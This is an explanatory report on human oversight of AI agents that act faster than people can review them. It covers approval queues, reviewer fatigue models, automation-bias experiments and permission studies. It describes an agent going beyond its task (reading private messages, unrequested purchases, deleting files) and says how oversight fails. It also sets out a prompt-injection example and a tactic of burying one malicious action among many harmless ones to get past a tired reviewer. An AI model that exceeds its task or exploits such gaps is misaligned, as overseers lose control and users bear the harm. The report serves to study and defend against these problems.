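# Human oversight of AI agents that act faster than people can review

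## What agents do and where people can supervise them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through software and reading the results. Businesses use agents for tasks such as writing code, answering customers and handling purchases. Human oversight of an agent means monitoring it, checking its work, stepping in or overruling it. Policymakers and developers treat oversight as a main safeguard, but speed makes it harder to provide. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that mistakes can be damaging or irreversible. A chatbot's user has a moment to doubt a wrong answer, whereas an agent may act on one before anyone sees it.

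### One task, step by step

A shop might use an agent to reorder stock. The manager tells the agent to keep every product on the shelves and spend no more than $5,000 a week. The agent reads the sales and stock records and calculates that coffee will run out by Thursday. It picks a supplier and submits an order through the supplier's website. It then reads the reply, which may be a confirmation, a new price or a notice that the supplier has no coffee, and chooses its next step. Each search of the records and each order is a tool call, meaning one action through outside software.

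*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides such a system into three parts. The model generates text, including proposals for what to do next. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The environment is whatever the actions change, in this case the shop's records and the supplier's order book. The model only proposes an order and the harness carries it out, so a developer can build a pause, a spending cap or a log into the harness, whatever the model proposes. Because permissions also come from the harness, a model's authority may not match its skill, and Zhu and Cai note that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

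The manager can supervise the agent at six points in this cycle. Before the agent starts, she can set limits, such as a list of permitted suppliers and a rule that any order above $1,000 must be sent to her for a decision, which is called escalation. She can also ask for a plan and approve it before the agent places any orders. While the agent works, she can approve single actions through a permission prompt, such as "Order 200 bags of coffee for $900?", and the agent holds the order until she answers. Or she can let the orders go through and monitor them as they are placed. If something looks wrong, she can stop the agent, although this does not cancel orders it has already placed. At the end of the week, she can review the orders and tighten the limits if, for example, the agent bought too much milk.

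Approving a plan takes the least effort of these checks during a task, but it covers only what the plan mentions. A plan to "restock coffee", for example, doesn't specify the quantity, price or supplier. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. This is risky because the agent can change course after any reply it reads.

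### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings when applied to AI agents because it came from several older fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace three meanings to these fields. In aviation, a person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person's feedback helps train the system. The phrase can therefore describe both a manager who approves a payment and a worker who labels photographs.

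Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. An action with a human in the loop waits for her approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless she steps in. They illustrate the difference with two neighboring levels on an influential scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves it, and at level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The two might look identical on screen, but if the shop's manager goes to lunch, a level 5 system will still be holding the coffee order when she comes back, while a level 6 system will have sent it to the supplier.

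A human over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in aggregate. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance and periodic review as two further forms of being on the loop, and do not use this third term. The separate term is still useful because a person over the loop never deals with individual actions.

| Position | The manager's part in a coffee order | Cost in time | What she can prevent |
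|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves or refuses it before it goes out | Every order waits for her | Any bad order that she recognizes as bad |
| On the loop | Watches it go out and can cancel it or stop the agent | No wait for the agent, constant attention from her | Later orders, and this one if she is quick enough |
| Over the loop | Sets the spending cap and reads the weekly totals | No wait per order, some hours of setup and review | Orders outside the limits, and repeats of a mistake she finds later |

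Each position fails differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes approval in the loop as the strongest and slowest control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Rubber-stamping becomes more likely because people pay less attention as requests accumulate (approval fatigue) and tend to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias). Supervision on the loop depends on vigilance, which declines over time. A person over the loop learns of individual harm late.

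Darapaneni and colleagues call approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that works through a long task. That is too strong for many agents in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, few enough for a person to review. The claim better fits the systems people want next. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

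A person in one of these positions does not necessarily have control. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control, and the legal concept of meaningful human control also requires more than a person's presence. The manager needs the information to judge an order, the authority to refuse it, and enough time to do either.

### How fast agents are

For the purposes of supervision, an agent or group of agents works at superhuman speed if it produces actions that need judgment faster than one person can judge them, even if some steps are slow.

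The speed at which models produce text gives a first idea of how far agents can outpace human reviewers. Models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares commercial models, listed GPT-6 Astra at 67 tokens a second and Claude Opus 5.5 at 94, both at their maximum settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89. Those speeds are equivalent to about 3,000 to 4,200 words a minute. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reached 1,581 tokens a second, or about 71,000 words a minute.

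*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) tested 94 Dutch speakers and found a similar average of 252. The leading models therefore write roughly 13 to 18 times as fast as an average adult reads, and Celeris-1 writes about 300 times as fast.

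Practice will not close that gap. The fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in a laboratory is no more than 800 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, and those readers saw the words flashed one at a time in the same spot. Reviewers also have to read for mistakes. Brysbaert describes old reading tests in which students had to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a paragraph. They read about 310 words a minute on primary-school texts, but on college-level texts they read 212 in one test and between 130 and 154 in another. These tests only loosely resemble a manager checking orders, and an agent's output is often code or tables instead of prose. Still, 238 words a minute is probably too high an estimate for a careful reviewer of difficult material.

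Some models on the same leaderboard take minutes rather than seconds to start answering. At its maximum setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 627 seconds, more than ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra took 348 seconds at its maximum setting and 2.6 at its low setting. If the shop's agent needs ten minutes to decide on one coffee order, the manager can easily keep up with the orders but not with the reasoning behind them. A model that generated 94 tokens a second for those ten minutes would produce around 44,000 words, about three hours of reading for one decision.

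Agents can also overwhelm a supervisor by working in large numbers, even if each one is slow. A hundred agents that each act once every ten minutes produce, on average, an action every six seconds. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic set nine agents to work in parallel on an open research problem. They ran for a combined total of more than 800 hours. Supervising them live would have meant following nine agents at once, and replaying all their work at normal speed would take one person more than twenty 40-hour weeks. The results make such setups attractive. By Anthropic's account, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task had set, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week.

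The two kinds of speed call for different remedies. When a single agent moves too fast, a developer can make it pause. But pausing a hundred agents gives their supervisor a hundred prompts to answer, so she needs fewer agents, more colleagues or a way to choose which prompts to review. If she reviews only some of them, she depends on the person or system that chooses them. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which concerns testing agents before release, makes the same point about people on the loop, whose monitoring works only if the system surfaces meaningful evidence and warnings.

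### Reversible actions and flawed data

An action that a reviewer misses matters more if nobody can undo it. The manager can cancel a coffee order until the supplier ships it. After that, she can return the coffee if she pays the postage, but she cannot return fresh milk. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a record, is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Mitchell and colleagues list other irreversible actions that agents might take: leaking sensitive information, making private data public, and moving money without authority.

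An action can often be reversed only for a limited time, so it matters how long a person takes to notice that it was harmful. This time is called the detection delay. An order that could have been cancelled at noon may be impossible to cancel by three. Restoring a system also leaves its outside effects in place, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats as a separate problem. If a shop restores its database to Monday's version, milk that was ordered after Monday will still be delivered.

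An agent does not have to reason badly to order too much milk. It may have worked from flawed data, which come in five kinds:

- Wrong data: a clerk typed 40 bags of coffee where the shelf holds 400, so the agent buys more.
- Outdated data: the agent reads last night's stock count, and this morning's delivery is not in it.
- Missing data: nobody recorded an order that a colleague placed by phone, so the agent places it again.
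- Misread data: the record correctly lists 12 cases, and the agent takes them for 12 single bags.
- Planted data: a supplier's catalog contains hidden text telling any agent that reads it to buy the most expensive brand.

The last example is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an agent reads are intended to redirect it from its user's task. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that this can work because a model processes its user's instructions and the documents it retrieves as one undivided sequence of text.

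Flawed data weaken even the strictest form of approval. Suppose an agent asks permission to order 200 bags of coffee because an incorrect stock record shows only 40 left. The manager checks the same record, sees 40 and approves. To catch the mistake, she would have to walk to the shelf, and the approval would take ten minutes instead of ten seconds.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for a person to approve an action slows the agent down. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and a shop whose agent waits overnight for approval of a coffee order may open without coffee. In some cases waiting defeats the purpose of the action. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, so people can only adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. If the agent acts without waiting, people lose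 the chance to stop a harmful action and can only try to notice the harm afterward and repair what they still can.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend mixing the positions according to the stakes, putting a person in the loop only when the value is above a certain amount or the people affected are vulnerable. The shop's manager might approve orders above $1,000 herself, glance at the running list for the rest and set a weekly cap on everything. This focuses her attention on the orders where a mistake would cost the most. But she has to choose the thresholds before she knows what will go wrong, and five unwanted orders of $950 each would fall below both the approval threshold and the cap.

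## How much a person can review: the arithmetic and the models

The thresholds the manager sets determine how many requests reach her, but she has only 3,600 seconds in an hour to answer them. Simple arithmetic gives the number of requests she can handle, how long agents wait for her, and how many actions go unreviewed if they don't wait.

### The reviewer's load

A reviewer's load is the share of her time that she would need to answer every request:

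load = requests per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Suppose the shop has grown into a chain with ten agents. Each agent sends 60 requests an hour, and the manager needs 15 seconds to review one. Reviewing an hour's 600 requests would take 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours, so the load is 2.5. The chain would need the equivalent of two and a half people reviewing constantly.

At a more realistic load of 80%, one person has 2,880 seconds an hour for reviews, enough for 192 requests, or 32% of the total. The other 408 must go to someone else, run without review or not run at all. Even 80% may be too high. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examines how many drones one person can supervise and cites earlier research in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the manager could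 review 168 requests, or 28%.

These results depend heavily on each review taking 15 seconds. An average adult reads about 60 words in that time, which might be enough to check a coffee order but is too little for a contract. Review time also varies by field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that programs can check software, so its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. If each review took five minutes, one person at 80% load could handle fewer than ten an hour.

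Mistakes missed in review add to the reviewer's workload when she has to fix them later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of workplaces that use AI, counts a reviewer's time on a task as the review plus any later repair. Suppose 2% of the orders the manager approves turn out to be wrong, and each takes her ten minutes to fix. The average request then takes her 27 seconds instead of 15, and at 80% load she can handle only 107 an hour.

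The manager could try to read faster. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each extra second of review catches fewer errors than the one before, so halving the time spent on a request loses less than half of the catches. If 15 seconds catches half of the errors that review could ever catch, 7.5 seconds catches 29% of them. She would find more errors in total by skimming 384 requests than by spending 15 seconds on each of 192. But this holds only if the first seconds of a review are the most productive. They may not be, because she has to work out what an order is for before she can notice a wrong quantity.

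Growth in demand makes the problem worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, proves that if review time is fixed while demand keeps rising, the share of work reviewers accept must fall toward zero as fast as demand grows, or the backlog will grow without limit. If the chain doubled its agents every year and kept one reviewer, she would see 32% of requests this year, 16% next year and 8% the year after.

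### How long a request waits

A reviewer with time to spare can still have a queue, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. When three come at once, two of them wait. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from sending a request to getting an answer:

average delay = review time ÷ (1 − load)

At 80% load and 15 seconds per review, the average delay is 75 seconds, made up of 60 seconds in the queue and 15 seconds of review. As load increases, the delay rises slowly at first and then very fast.

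| Requests per hour | Load | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 192 | 80% | 75 seconds |
| 216 | 90% | 150 seconds |
| 228 | 95% | 300 seconds |

Increasing the load from 192 requests an hour to 228 adds 19% to the manager's work and makes the average delay four times as long. At a load of 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog never stops growing. If the manager tried to answer all 600 requests an hour and never took a break, she would clear 240 and fall another 360 behind every hour. After eight hours, 2,880 requests would be waiting, which is twelve more hours of work.

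The formula holds only if one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive, and the requests come at random and independently of each other. The load must also stay steady and below 1 long enough for the average to settle. Review times must vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

Real review times may vary less than this or more. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that accounts for this variation. If every review took exactly 15 seconds, the average delay at 80% load would be 45 seconds. If nine reviews in ten took 5 seconds and the tenth took 105, the average review would still take 15 seconds, but the average delay would be 165 seconds. USENIX's *Queues and You*, slides for engineers who run computer systems, gives a version of the formula that also covers uneven arrivals. Delays are longer still when requests come in bursts, as they might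 if every agent started work at nine o'clock.

The simple formula also assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait, but an agent that stops at a permission prompt sends nothing more until it gets an answer. If all ten agents work this way, at most ten requests can be waiting at once, and the standard formula for a small closed group gives an average delay of about 34 seconds instead of 75. Because stopped agents do no work, the ten send about 163 requests an hour instead of 192. The 75-second figure fits better when requests come from hundreds of agents, or from agents that carry on with other tasks while they wait.

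Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, includes a formula for several reviewers who share one queue. If the chain paid four people to supervise the ten agents, each person would be busy 62.5% of the time, and the average delay for all 600 requests would be about 18 seconds.

A cheaper option is to tell the agents about the limits in advance so that they propose fewer actions that need a decision. *SARC* argues that halving the requests this way helps an overloaded team more than adding staff. That is probably true of cost, but the formula for several reviewers doesn't support it for speed. With one reviewer and 192 requests, halving the requests reduces the average delay from 75 seconds to 25, while adding a second reviewer reduces it to 18.

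Designers also have to decide what happens when no reviewer answers in time. *SARC* sets a time limit for each request and refuses the action if the limit passes. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. By the simple formula, with 15-second reviews, about one request in 3,000 would time out at 80% load and about one in seven at 95%. If the system instead let actions run after the limit, they would skip review most often when reviewers were busiest.

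A long queue may also change how people review. Every second a reviewer spends on one request delays all the requests behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving will therefore let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked when the queue is congested, and spend less time on the rest. In their model this is a rational choice, made without any fatigue or carelessness.

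### What the delay does to an agent's speed

Suppose an agent takes 2 seconds over a step, and 10% of its steps wait 75 seconds for approval, with 60 seconds in the queue and 15 in review. The average step then takes 2 + (0.1 × 75) = 9.5 seconds, almost five times as long as it would without approval. Because most of the wait is in the queue, a less busy reviewer would speed up the agent more than a faster one with the same load. Asking for approval less often would also help. If only 1% of steps waited 75 seconds, the average step would take 2.75 seconds.

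Rare but very long waits can matter more than all of these. If one step in 1,000 waits eight hours because the manager has gone home, that alone adds almost 29 seconds to the average step.

### What happens before a person can stop it

If the manager is on the loop, the cost of her slowness takes a different form, because the agent keeps acting until she stops it:

actions before a stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

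An agent that acts every 2 seconds completes 45 actions in the 90 seconds it takes a manager to notice a problem (60 seconds), decide what to do (20) and stop the agent (10). If ten such agents have read the same incorrect stock record, they complete 450. Some of these actions may be harmless, and the count doesn't measure how bad each one is, since deleting one database could do more damage than placing 450 unwanted coffee orders.

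Most of the time it takes to stop an agent is usually spent noticing the problem. A manager who looks at the log every half hour will notice a new problem after 15 minutes on average, provided she recognizes it the first time she sees it. By then, a single agent acting every two seconds has completed 450 actions. A better stop button that saved her ten seconds would prevent only five actions. To limit the agent to ten actions, she would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent within 20 seconds.

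Cummings and Mitchell studied the same difficulty with drones. They started from an existing formula for how many machines one person can supervise:

machines per person = (time a machine can run unattended ÷ time it takes to help it) + 1

If an agent can work for ten minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute, a person could supervise 11 agents. This leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for help, either because the supervisor is busy with another agent or because she hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the helping time. If agents wait two minutes on average, the number a person could supervise falls from 11 to four.

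Cummings and Mitchell applied the extended formula to a simulation in which operators supervised four drones on a military mission. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could manage by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated version, where operators dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit, so the number a person can supervise well may be lower. The percentages may not carry over to office software, but an agent that has gone wrong, like a drone that has drifted off course, can look normal from outside.

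### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The calculations so far assume that the manager's last review of the day is as good as her first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan, an independent researcher, instead simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request, and found that sending her more actions to review can make the system less safe.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or installing a package. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. A program that he calls the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to the simulated reviewer, so lowering the threshold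 sends her more actions.

The reviewer's reliability is the probability that she catches a dangerous action when it reaches her. Turan sets it with this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

The reviewer's capacity is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Up to that point, she catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, she catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onward. She never recovers, because the formula includes no breaks.

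Turan ran the simulation for three capacities and varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to escalate.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can run because the guard doesn't escalate it or because the reviewer misses it. If the guard escalates very little, many dangerous actions score below the threshold and run without review. Escalating more of them helps at first, because the reviewer is still fresh. After she passes her capacity, each new request makes her less reliable on all the requests that follow. More of the new requests are also harmless, because the guard has already sent her the actions it scored as riskiest.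 At some point, escalating more actions increases the danger she misses through fatigue by more than it reduces the danger from unreviewed actions.

Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25, and a dangerous action is the 60th to reach her. She has a 30% chance of catching it. If the guard had let 30 of the harmless actions ahead of it run automatically, the dangerous action would have been the 30th, and her chance of catching it would have been 90%.

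An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions, but its chance of success rose to roughly 80% with about 250. Escalating less therefore forced the attacker to send more harmless actions but didn't prevent the attack.

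The pattern in the table is more informative than the numbers. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan chose the fatigue curve himself. He acknowledges that the curve produces the result. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, even at only 60%, escalating every request would let the least danger through. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people tire in this way.

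The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the 125, Turan's formula would give 61%, 52% and 36% for full escalation, whereas his figures are 69%, 57% and 39%. By this arithmetic, his simulated reviewer met more of the dangerous actions late, when she was already tired.

The labels are also uncertain, because they are one person's judgments on a small set that he deliberately filled with hard cases. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, whose labels agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The guard was also weak on these cases, and could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost every safe one too. A better guard would change the share of actions that is safest to escalate.

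Even so, the model accounts for the attention that a harmless request uses up, while a simple count of reviews includes only the 15 seconds it takes. This is one argument for using an automated reviewer to clear routine actions before they reach a person.

### Bainbridge's ironies and being out of the loop

Turan's reviewer would presumably recover overnight, but automation can also weaken a supervisor over months and years, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about people who ran industrial plants and flew aircraft.

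She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the routine work the machine now does, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not fix it. Operators therefore need more skill than before, but they get less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they rarely need it.

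An operator who takes over from a machine also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act before she has had time to do this.

Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't reliably help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within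 seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Later researchers described a person in this position as "out of the loop". Mitchell and colleagues attribute the problem to a shift from taking part to passively receiving information, which weakens the person's situation awareness, or grasp of what is happening around her. One possible remedy is to automate only part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested different ways of dividing a task between person and computer, including intermediate ones meant to keep the person involved.

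Researchers disagree about how well such experiments predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data this way because, they argue, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. As the title of their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, indicates, they do not accept their critics' findings as a proper test of that idea.

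For AI agents, the strength of Bainbridge's argument depends on how often the agent fails, how long a person must watch it, and how much of the work she still does herself.

A manager who reviews 192 requests an hour sees nine or ten harmful ones every hour if one in 20 is harmful, which keeps her in practice. If one in 1,000 is harmful, she sees one about every five hours and gets little practice. Bainbridge drew the same contrast and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But a system is not necessarily less safe because its manager is out of practice. Suppose she catches 80% of harmful requests when they are common and only 20% when they are rare. The harmful requests she misses are 1% of all requests when one in 20 is harmful, but only 0.08% when one in 1,000 is. The more reliable agent is still safer unless its failures are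 much more damaging.

The half-hour limit on attention applies most clearly to a person on the loop who watches a log in which almost nothing goes wrong. A person in the loop who answers 192 prompts an hour, or one about every 19 seconds, has plenty to do, so her problem is closer to the fatigue in Turan's model. A person over the loop isn't watching, but she can still lose her skills and her sense of what the agent has been doing.

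Practice matters most when a person must take over quickly. A pilot cannot pause an aircraft in the air, but a developer can usually stop a coding agent and spend an hour reading what it has done. She still has to understand the code, however, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who supervised coding agents grew so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. An agent that handles live payments is more like the aircraft, because stopping it may itself cause harm.

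Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. The manager could similarly place Monday's orders herself. This would help her keep skills she already has, but Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would never have run a plant by hand. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about people who use agents for work they have not yet learned. A manager who has ordered coffee for ten years may notice that 200 bags is too many for January, but someone who has only ever approved an agent's orders has less to compare it with.

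## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems and agents

In the 1990s, psychologists used simulated cockpits to measure how often people who supervise an automated system miss its mistakes. Researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI agents.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

An automated aid can lead its supervisor to make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem that the aid failed to flag. The shop's manager would make one if an agent's summary left out a late delivery and she never looked at the delivery list. A commission error is following the aid's wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. She would make one if she approved an order for 200 bags of coffee while standing next to a full shelf.

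*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes a classic comparison of people with and without such an aid. Skitka, a psychologist, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times over about an hour.

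Half the students had an aid that announced these events and displayed the right response. The aid showed nothing for six events, and its instructions for six others contradicted the map or the gauges. Skitka told the students that the instruments were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
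| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid ignored every wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. People can evidently rely on a system even when they underestimate it. On average, students with the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

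The aid still helped overall. The students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have reduced their total number of correct responses, provided they relied on it as heavily. This total also gives every mistake equal weight, but outside the laboratory one missed engine fire is worse than many missed radio calls.

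Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, with the second student watching the same screen while doing multiplication problems. Some learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Others got an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the explanation reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a second approver or a reminder to check carefully will make approving an agent's actions safer.

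Trained professionals have the same problem, so students' indifference to an imaginary aircraft is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots saw a false engine fire message. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire to check. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they said afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

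Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested in *Automation Bias* whether pilots would check more if they had to answer for their performance. Imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's account of what she checked before approving something is weak evidence that she checked it.

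### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger experiment with an AI agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a separate model that reviews each action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

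Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

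The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that it allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
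| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block by either the people or the automated reviewer were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone.

The people added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the automated reviewer. They blocked 15% of the commands it caught but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had done equally well on both, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed instead of six. The 5% figure rests on only those six commands, but the pattern makes sense if some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

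How a developer combines human and automated review matters a great deal. If a person could overrule the automated reviewer, only commands that both blocked would be stopped, which with these testers would be 137 commands, or 13%. A person who knew that the automated reviewer had objected would probably check the command more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, but the testers' starting rate was already below the 20% at which the reviewer in his model ends.

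Fatigue therefore accounts for only a small part of what the testers missed. If every tester had blocked at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers probably weren't reading the prompts closely even at the start, and shorter sessions would not fix that.

Even the decline is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic does not report how many testers passed 50 prompts, give margins of error or say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing was not random, the testers who passed 50 prompts may have included more of the fastest clickers, and the rate could have fallen without anyone becoming tired.

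Anthropic sells the product that did well, so its choice of commands and conditions deserves scrutiny. It also doesn't report the false alarm rate for this experiment, which is the share of harmless commands that people or the automated reviewer stopped. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless in practice.

The testers also had little at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. But Anthropic says that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those are probably harmless. Even if developers working on their own projects were careful enough to catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch only 41%.

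The experiment is less informative about flawed data, because the swapped commands were dangerous on their face.

### Rules that people write in advance

A person could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Yan registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

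Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let eight actions run and escalated the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

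| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
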